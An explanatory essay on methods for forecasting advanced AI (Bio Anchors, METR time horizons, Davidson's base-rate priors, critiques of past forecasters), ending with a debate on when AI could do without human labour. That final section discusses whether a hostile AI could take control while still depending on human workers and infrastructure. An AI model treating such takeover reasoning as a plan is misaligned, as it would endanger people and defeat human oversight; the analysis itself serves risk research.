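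It is too early to call the record of this method good. Only one of these dates, 2010, has passed, and it was wrong. The AI Futures group considers the record "surprisingly good", especially compared with what most people at the time would have said, but the remaining dates look good mainly to people who already expect advanced AI within the next decade or so.

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as "Bio Anchors", used the brain differently. She asked how much computing it would take to train a system with human-like abilities, not just to run one. The blogger Scott Alexander set out the method in a 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, and returned to it in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. It has four steps:

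1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce this amount over time as researchers find more efficient methods.
4. Work out when a developer could afford what remains, given falling prices and rising budgets.

No one knew how to do step 2, the translation, with confidence, so Cotra took a weighted average of several biological comparisons, or anchors. One anchor assumed that training would need as much computation as all animal brains had performed over evolutionary history. Others depended on how far ahead a system had to plan, from seconds to years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

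### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that the whole approach was unsound. He saw no good reason why the amount of computing that evolution or a brain used should determine how much an AI would need, and he expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this with powered flight. People could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and steady improvement in an existing machine does not describe that change well.

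Yudkowsky went further and said that Cotra's date was too late. He argued that if existing methods would not produce advanced AI until the 2050s, people would keep looking for better ones and would probably find them sooner.

In his 2022 review, Alexander found the first two arguments persuasive but thought they mostly made the date more uncertain rather than earlier. In the section of her report that he reproduces, Cotra had also allowed for the chance of breakthroughs, beyond steady gains in efficiency, that would cut the cost of training from "astronomically large" to feasible. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed partly about how likely such breakthroughs were and whether any calculation could represent them.

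By 2026 Alexander saw no sign of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had expected. AI had improved mainly through more computing and better use of it, much as Cotra had assumed. The main surprise was that models arrived in 2024 that do more computing while answering a question, but Alexander considers this too small a change to vindicate Yudkowsky. He still credits Yudkowsky with being right about the direction, since most informed estimates are now earlier than 2050. This credit should be modest for now, because fast progress of any kind supports an argument that AI will arrive early by one route or another, and advanced AI has not yet arrived.

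### How Cotra's inputs fared

Forecasters can already check the report's inputs, even though the date it forecasts is decades away. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model, with data from the research organisation Epoch AI. The key quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

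Alexander puts the distance from the largest AI system of 2020 to the required level at about twelve powers of ten. At a constant rate of growth, the time to cover it is

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

which gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, the dates are roughly 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow down.

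Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they underestimated how quickly better methods would make training more efficient. They assumed an improvement of about 30% each year, while the actual improvement was about 200%, or threefold. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which they had left out.

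Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimize something that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with fewer gains left to make. Even if Cotra had used the paper's figure unchanged, her estimate would have been well short of threefold.

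She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist picked out the same passage at the time and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main criticism was that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two weak guesses.

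The report also understated its uncertainty. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as today's typical estimates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, attributed this overconfidence to Cotra's use of single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This is like leaving the τ²/m term out of Farmer and Lafond's formula. That term represents uncertainty about the slope, and it becomes the larger of the two terms once a forecast extends further ahead than the past record goes back.

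When Crox put the new data into Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. The new data corrects the extended trend, but the forecast still depends on the untested assumption that a certain amount of effective compute will produce advanced AI. The new date's agreement with current opinion is weak support for it, because many of the people who hold that opinion are looking at the same trends.

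### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what AI systems can do rather than comparing them with the brain. People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in programming, and a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has published these estimates since March 2025 for models going back to 2019, but omits some releases.

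In 2025 METR estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Progress has so far been faster than that rate implied. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Two doublings over the next fourteen months would have produced a horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes, but METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At the old rate, models would not have reached 12 hours until about May 2027, some fifteen months later.

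Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on these results, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

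A short window shows a real change of pace sooner but gives a less certain slope. The choice can move a forecast by about a year. Going from 12 hours to 167, about one working month, takes 3.8 doublings. AI would reach that level around May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in the spring of 2028 if each takes seven.

The starting point is also uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is above the 2025 trend, so the finding that progress beat that trend seems fairly safe. But the interval covers 3.7 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a working month. It is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few that it fails for METR to tell where its limit lies. In its February 2026 progress report, METR describes the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

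In November 2026 METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

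These results matter for translating time horizons into claims about real work, because most of METR's earlier tasks were well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that much real work has none of these qualities. It depends on other people, its goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done it well. A one-month horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month.

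Two other tests found a similar gap. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made great progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each 1% costs about $2,500 when people do the work, so they could have achieved about 4% with the same budget. The other test included later and stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

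Forecasters who use METR's trend must also decide whether it will stay exponential. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that shortages of chips, money or electricity could slow progress, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. The paper also argues that the horizon must eventually rise faster than any exponential, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

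These choices can affect a forecast more than the measurements do. Kokotajlo's switch from three-year to one-year tasks removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace. Earlier, in December 2025, his group moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because it changed how it modelled AI's effect on AI research, and less because of new evidence about AI progress.

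## Arguments from past forecasts to the date of advanced AI

Anyone who finds these modelling choices too uncertain can argue from the record of past forecasts instead of from trends. Four such arguments lead to quite different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

### Past dates were too early

AI "has been ten years away for much longer than I have been alive", a reader complained in a MetaFilter discussion in October 2017. Spelled out, the argument runs:

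1. Every forecast date for advanced AI that has passed was too early.
2. Today's forecasters are likely to make the same mistake.
3. Therefore advanced AI will probably arrive later than they say.

On any demanding definition of advanced AI, every forecast date that has passed was too early. Censoring would make this true even if the forecasters had been excellent, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until the technology arrives.

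The record looks less one-sided when every forecast is judged on the same question. In Michie's 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists correctly predicted that human-level machines would not exist by 2022.

The 1950s and 1960s may also have been an unusually bad period for forecasts. According to a commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* found that most technology predictions failed and that too much optimism was more common than too much caution, but that predictions from around 1900 did far better than those from 1950 to 1970. If that is right, Simon and Minsky shared the optimism of their time, and their errors are a poor guide to those of forecasters in 2026.

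Even if today's forecasts for human-level AI are too early, it is hard to know how much later the dates should be. The table shows the actual wait for human-level AI divided by the wait that forecasters expected.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Ratio so far | Ratio if AI arrives in 2035 | Ratio if AI arrives in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 20 years | at least 3.3 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Michie's survey, 1972 (median) | 50 years | at least 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
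| Moravec, 1988 | 22 years | at least 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

Someone who expects AI in 2035 will conclude that the 1972 survey was off by about a quarter and correct today's forecasts only slightly, while someone who expects it in 2100 will conclude that the survey was off by a factor of 2.6 and make a large correction. Both will then take the record as support for what they already believed. Only the figures in the "so far" column don't depend on the disputed date, and they show a large error for Simon but a small one for the survey.

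The argument also holds only if today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones. Simon had a handful of programs as evidence, while forecasters now have years of measurements of systems that write software. Measurements don't guarantee an accurate date, since Moravec had them too. A better reason to doubt the resemblance is that in many recent errors about AI, such as those about the Putnam competition and the Mathematical Olympiad, forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

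Correcting today's forecasts for the errors of the 1960s would move them later and correcting for these recent errors would move them earlier, but neither correction is reliable. Passing an examination is much easier than doing all human intellectual work, and the 2016 researchers' forecast for folding laundry was too early. The early failures are a good reason to distrust a confident forecast that AI is close, but they don't justify adding a fixed number of years to every forecast.

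### Nobody can know the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the record to attack a different kind of confidence, the belief that advanced AI must be far away. His argument, from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), can be put in four steps:

1. Experts have often thought a technology was decades away, or impossible, a few years before it arrived.
2. They also thought so when it really was decades away, so their opinion says little about the date.
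3. AI experts who think advanced AI is decades away are in the same position.
4. Therefore nobody can confidently date advanced AI more than a year or two ahead.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi also said in 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but says he didn't keep the citation.

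Yudkowsky suggests that experts judge how far away a goal is by how hard the work feels with their present tools. In 1933, physicists split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with other particles, and Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". In machine learning, the tools change quickly. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do to become something one computer-science graduate can do in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, so someone outside the leading project may still think a problem is fifty years from being solved on the day that project solves it.

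Yudkowsky tested his view on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that advanced AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored between 50 and 60%, and within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%. The prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but he thought the researcher who made it might be feeling nervous.

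Yudkowsky also cites the 2016 survey in which researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. He concludes that people asked for an estimate they can't make will say whatever sounds respectable. Commenters on the essay offer a less damning explanation. The researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for four specific jobs and for one they expected to be automated especially late, so they may have pushed the final date later to stay consistent. Under either explanation, few of them had thought hard about the answer.

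The argument's main weakness is its choice of examples. Yudkowsky picked cases in which a technology came sooner than experts expected, and the MetaFilter reader objected to this very passage, saying that AI had the "exact opposite problem". Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection. He does not claim that a technology always arrives soon after someone says "fifty years", and he points out that people also said it about flight when it was true. But his second step requires experts to be about equally likely to say it whether or not it is true, and a few stories can't show that.

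Suppose experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when it is true, and 50% of the time when the technology is less than five years off. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of the technology arriving within five years, and otherwise expected a wait of decades, should lower the 20% to about 12% after hearing experts say "decades away". The experts' opinion is then weak but useful evidence. A commenter who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did similarly argues that a secret project could be close to success, but that the absence of any sign of one is some evidence against it.

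Fission may also be a poor model for AI. A pile of uranium either sustains a chain reaction or doesn't, so an outsider could see little before it worked, whereas AI systems have acquired abilities one after another, in public. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, expected certain advances to give ample warning of human-level AI. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replies that this helps only if there is enough time between those advances and the arrival of such AI.

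Yudkowsky thinks no sign will be clear enough. His title refers to experiments from 1968 in which students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. He thinks a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that nothing will do this for AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted his practical conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

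Yudkowsky expected that researchers would find AI impressive in conversation only once it was already advanced AI, and that saying AI was ten years away would become respectable only "very soon before the end". Chatbots have since come to converse well, and forecasters have openly given median estimates of less than ten years. Either advanced AI is very near, or some of the signs he expected only near the end appeared well before it.

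If nobody can know when advanced AI will arrive, the reasonable response is a wide probability distribution that includes early dates as well as late ones. Someone who is sure that it won't arrive before 2050 is claiming to know a good deal about the date, and can't support that claim by arguing that nobody knows.

How much probability to give early dates is a separate question, and people who admit great ignorance can answer it very differently. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next 200 years gives 5% to the next ten. If they instead thought the wait equally likely to be 1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000 years, they would give the next ten about 33%, more than six times as much.

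### A base rate for ambitious technologies

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the wait for AI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is twenty before every roll, including the last. A forecaster could therefore be right to say "about twenty years away" every year, even though the predicted date moves later each time.

This defence has a limit. If the chance of advanced AI had been one in twenty each year since 1956, the chance of getting through 70 years without it would be 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. Anyone who started with that estimate should have lowered it by now. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, works out by how much. His argument is roughly this:

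1. The history of ambitious research suggests a chance, 1/m, that a new field reaches its central goal in its first year.
2. Each year of failure is evidence that the goal is harder than that, and lowers the chance by a definite amount.
3. AI researchers have been trying since 1956 and have not succeeded.
4. Therefore the chance of success next year is 1/(m + n), where n is the number of years of failure.

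Davidson's formula estimates the chance of developing a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It generalizes Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century method for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures alone. The formula puts the chance of success in the first year at 1/m. Laplace's rule sets m at 2, which implies a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. These chances are absurdly high for a project like AI, so Davidson chose a much larger m.

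To get the chance of success over k years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … = (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

k/(m + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for m is 300. In 2026, n is 70, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

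The value of m matters far more than the years of failure, unless it is quite small.

| First-year chance | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Someone who always thought AI would be very hard, such as a person who starts from a probability of 1/300, has learned little from seventy years without it. This counts against the argument that past failures should make people much more pessimistic, which applies most strongly to the early optimists.

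Davidson bases his range for m on four reference classes. He finds technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build the most relevant. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and then adjusts for having picked only successes. He conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within the first century of effort, which corresponds to m = 300. There is better data on notable mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which is solved each year, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably choose figures that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

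### Counting research and computing instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. If research in a field grows by a typical 4.3% a year, he wants this to give the same answer as counting years. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained about two and a half typical years of growth. On this count the 70 years since 1956 become 175, the next ten become 25, and the chance of success within ten years is

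25/(300 + 175 + 24) ≈ 5%

This is almost twice the earlier figure, even though the method also counts more failures. The extra attempts in the next decade raise the figure more than the extra failures lower it, because 300 is still the largest term in the denominator.

He counted computing power in a similar way, using the largest amount ever used to develop a single AI system. To compare this with research, he assumed that five doublings of computing equaled one doubling of total research. At typical growth, research doubles in about 16.5 years, so each doubling of computing counts as about 3.3 typical years. By his figures, the largest amount doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. If the largest system of 2036 used $100 million of computing, the amount would double 11 times after 2020, and the chance of success by 2036 would be 7%. If the system used $100 billion, the amount would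 double 21 times after 2020, and the chance would be 13%.

Davidson's published estimates cover the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036.

| What he counts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in the largest amount of computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computing is above both 7% and 13% because he also gave weight to versions based on biological comparisons, some of which start counting much later than 1956 and so leave out most of the failures. After combining all the methods and allowing a 10% initial chance that advanced AI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance that it would be developed by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

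Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's model with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy rejects the whole model, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability and that the result is therefore useless. The objection works against Laplace's rule, where counting trials in months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. It is weaker against Davidson's model, because he starts from the chance of success over a long period. If that chance is 25% in the first century, counting in months still gives 2.6% for the next ten years. But the 25% is partly a judgement, and changing the unit does not make it more reliable.

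A comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* points out that the same formula should apply to other ambitious goals, such as mind reading or an end to ageing. Davidson uses this as a check on m. He supposes that researchers are trying to build ten transformative technologies and expects, on average, less than half of one to arrive in a decade, which suggests a first-year chance below 1/100 for each, or m above 100. The formula can be crude, as the例 of molecular manufacturing shows. With m = 300 and a start in 1986, the formula gives molecular manufacturing a 2.9% chance within ten years, slightly more than advanced AI, because it has had fewer years of failure. Hardly anyone was working on it in most of those years, so here too it would be better to measure effort than time.

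Another commenter would count the people interested in the date of AI. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling period, so a randomly chosen one should expect to live near AI's arrival. The argument assumes that one can treat oneself as a random draw from that group, which is disputed. It would also have misled most people who wondered about the date in 1970, when their number was growing too.

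The most serious limitation, which Davidson states himself, is that his method ignores what AI systems can do. He thought in 2021 that this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near the goal. After five more years of progress, the same omission may make them too low. Someone who starts from a 5% chance of advanced AI within ten years, and thinks recent progress is ten times as likely if advanced AI is that close as if it isn't, should raise their estimate to about 34%. A base rate is a sensible place to start, but the evidence this one leaves out could easily matter more than the choice between years, research and computing.

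### Discounting people who were wrong before

The record can also count against particular forecasters:

1. Someone made confident, dramatic predictions about technology that proved wrong.
2. People who were overconfident before are likely to be overconfident again.
3. The same person now makes another confident, dramatic prediction.
4. Therefore others should give it less weight than the person's reputation would suggest.

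Ben Garfinkel applied this argument to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel was mainly concerned with Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would kill everyone, but his two clearest examples are about dates. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

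Garfinkel argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time, not that they should ignore Yudkowsky.

He calls his examples cherry-picked, which makes them much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated forecaster is right 90% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure, and an overconfident one only 50% of the time. If each made two such predictions, the overconfident forecaster would be 25 times as likely to get both wrong. But if a critic searched through twenty predictions to find two misses, either forecaster could have made them, since the calibrated one would miss about two and the overconfident one about ten. Readers would need to see the other eighteen predictions to tell which kind of forecaster made them.

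Such a list is also more likely to include old predictions. Garfinkel explains in the discussion of his post that he used them because it is clearer how they turned out. That is reasonable, but censoring then affects the records of individuals too. The long-range forecasts that can be scored now are the ones people made when they were young, because their later forecasts, which reflect decades of further thought, have not yet resolved.

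Whether Yudkowsky has changed is disputed. He has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes mostly concern his failure to see how dangerous AI could be, rather than overconfidence in forecasting. On dates, though, Yudkowsky does seem to have changed. In 2001 he named 2008 or 2010, but in the 2017 essay he held that nobody can predict such things more than a year or two ahead.

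Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. In the exchange that followed, he argued that people who open up a new subject will make mistakes, and that most people with clean records have made no large claims. He said he would adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take Yudkowsky's general view of the world very seriously. He also argued that someone who puts the chance of solving nanotechnology within a decade at 50% will probably recommend the same work as someone who puts it at 90%.

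Garfinkel answers that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different skills, which seems right for forecasts of dates. A person can deserve credit for noticing early that advanced AI might be dangerous and still be a poor source for the chance that it arrives by 2030. Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not done enough to show how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he still thinks the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. That suspicion seems reasonable, but to work out how much less weight to give Yudkowsky's forecasts, someone would have to score all his predictions and compare them with what other people were predicting at the time.

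A similar argument followed a forum post recommending Drexler's writing on AI. One reader asked why anyone should care what Drexler thinks now, when he reportedly came last among the seven Extropians with his predictions for 2026. The poster replied that he valued Drexler's arguments about which technologies are possible and what shape they might take, and that readers could judge these for themselves without deferring to Drexler. Another reader added that Drexler has almost entirely stopped predicting dates, and that in 1986 he correctly predicted a global hypertext system within a decade.

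The critic said that Drexler's arguments about what the future would be like had been highly persuasive but turned out badly wrong, and that Drexler's admirers still trusted him as much as before. The post's author asked how the predictions would look if everything on the list came true within another thirty years, which would mean that Drexler's timing had been off by a factor of two. The critic was very confident that no more than one of them would come true in that time.

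Readers can check Drexler's calculations of how molecular machines would behave without trusting him, so errors in his predicted dates don't undermine them. But his reported prediction of an economy partly outside the solar system by 2026 can't be defended by separating possibility from dates, because it was impossible in the time available.

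## Arguments about when AI could do without human labour

AI systems depend on human labour for electricity, repairs and chips, so some people argue that even a hostile AI would have to keep humans alive until something else could do this work. If they are right, the date when AI becomes self-sufficient matters separately from the date when it becomes advanced, because AI would need humans until it was self-sufficient.

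AI Impacts argues in detail that losing human labour would be risky for an AI. AI runs on graphics processors that last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few firms in different parts of the world, and much of the know-how exists only in their engineers' minds. An AI that lost all these people might work out how to do their jobs, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, for example by running its own power grid, people could detect the tests much more easily than a hidden intention.

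The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. A reader of the essay also complained that it overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never considers the problem from the AI's position. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers that an AI could use human infrastructure until it developed something better. Cotra likewise thinks that AI systems could plausibly take control while people still did key physical jobs for them. Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that AI is safe before it becomes self-sufficient.

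Cotra and Lee disagree on the premise about timing. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it will never exist.

### The work that people still do

The table lists the main things that would have to keep working, using examples from Cotra, Lee and AI Impacts.

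| What must keep working | What people do for it now |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power plants, make and fit spare parts, mend overhead lines |
| Raw materials | Work in mines and forests across the world |
| Chips | Turn quartz into wafers, etch the wafers, keep thousands of delicate machines adjusted |
| Data centres | Construct the buildings, run cables through crawl spaces, replace failing servers |
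| Robots | Build, charge and repair them |

Cotra adds that over a longer period, the AI systems would have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with pollution from their own factories, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. In January 2026, she thought they still lacked some of the necessary mental abilities too, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory.

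Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to estimate this number properly and track it over time, because it could fall far before reaching zero. One intermediate stage is a society in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively, although he hopes people would refuse to take part.

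Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such a society would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because the tasks robots can't do are so scattered. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces. Lee's argument seems stronger on this point, because automating 99% of each job removes 99% of the workers only if the remaining work can be combined into full-time jobs, which is hard when it is spread over thousands of places.

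### Robot bodies and robot brains

Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is inadequate. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need repairs after a few days.

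Self-driving cars provide some evidence for both views. Cotra points out that the cars themselves were good enough and the software was the hard part. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software at Waymo, Google's self-driving company, handled 99% of situations correctly. Getting to 99.99% meant making failures a hundred times rarer, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Once the software worked, Waymo still needed years to build vehicles and get permission to operate in new cities.

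Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, the right approach would be to extend that trend. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful robots this year and double their output every year. Counting this year's robots, after ten more years they will have made

10,000 × (2¹¹ − 1) ≈ 20 million

This might be enough on Cotra's view, since she thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, which would take about 12 to 16 years at the same rate. That fits his estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to that many robots. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the doubling starts, and Lee doesn't think today's robots count as a start.

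The calculation also assumes that the robots keep working. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs usually fall predictably once production is growing, but he doubts that anyone can predict reliability in the same way. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If every robot lasted a week, factories producing 10 million a year would keep only about 200,000 in service.

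Production could also more than double each year. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggests that car factories could switch to making robots, much as factories switched to military goods in wartime. Superintelligent AI would control the robots, or at first coach unskilled workers by phone. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so converting a tenth of that capacity would yield about 9 million robots a year if one robot replaced each vehicle. Converting existing factories would avoid the wait for new ones, but it would still require a robot worth making in such numbers.

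### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. AI systems with perfect hands would have the same problem if they had never learned these details.

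Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. They might do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on where the profits are. Lee isn't sure that a chip factory would run much faster without its workers, and he expects it has already automated most of its routine work. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that chip companies struggle to build new factories partly because they can't find enough trained people. Cotra agreed and expects AI companies' demand for chips to put great pressure on manufacturers to expand. This seems a good reason to expect heavy investment in automating chip factories.

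Collier pointed out that chips rely on thousands of components and materials whose makers may have less to gain from automation. The incentive to automate chip production is therefore a weaker reason to expect automation of the whole supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the tasks involved, just as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends heavily on robots becoming general in the way that language models did. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel during manual work.

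Cotra thinks that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies are keen to automate, face little of the regulation that slows consumer products, and could buy or build other parts of the supply chain. Lee's examples, delivery robots and driverless taxis, differ because they have to operate among the public. Cotra's argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power grids, which are mostly owned by other companies and often strictly regulated.

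### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

In January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and he has promised to keep scoring them until 2050. Brooks has worked on AI and robotics since 1976 and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, even though many readers had found them very pessimistic in 2018.

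Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates because he considered the results certain, which left 19 open. The table gives a selection.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI | 2023 to 2027 | Right; large language models filled this role in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right; the share was below 8.5% in 2025 |
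| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Called right early; Waymo served five major cities in 2025 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Called right early; nothing close exists |
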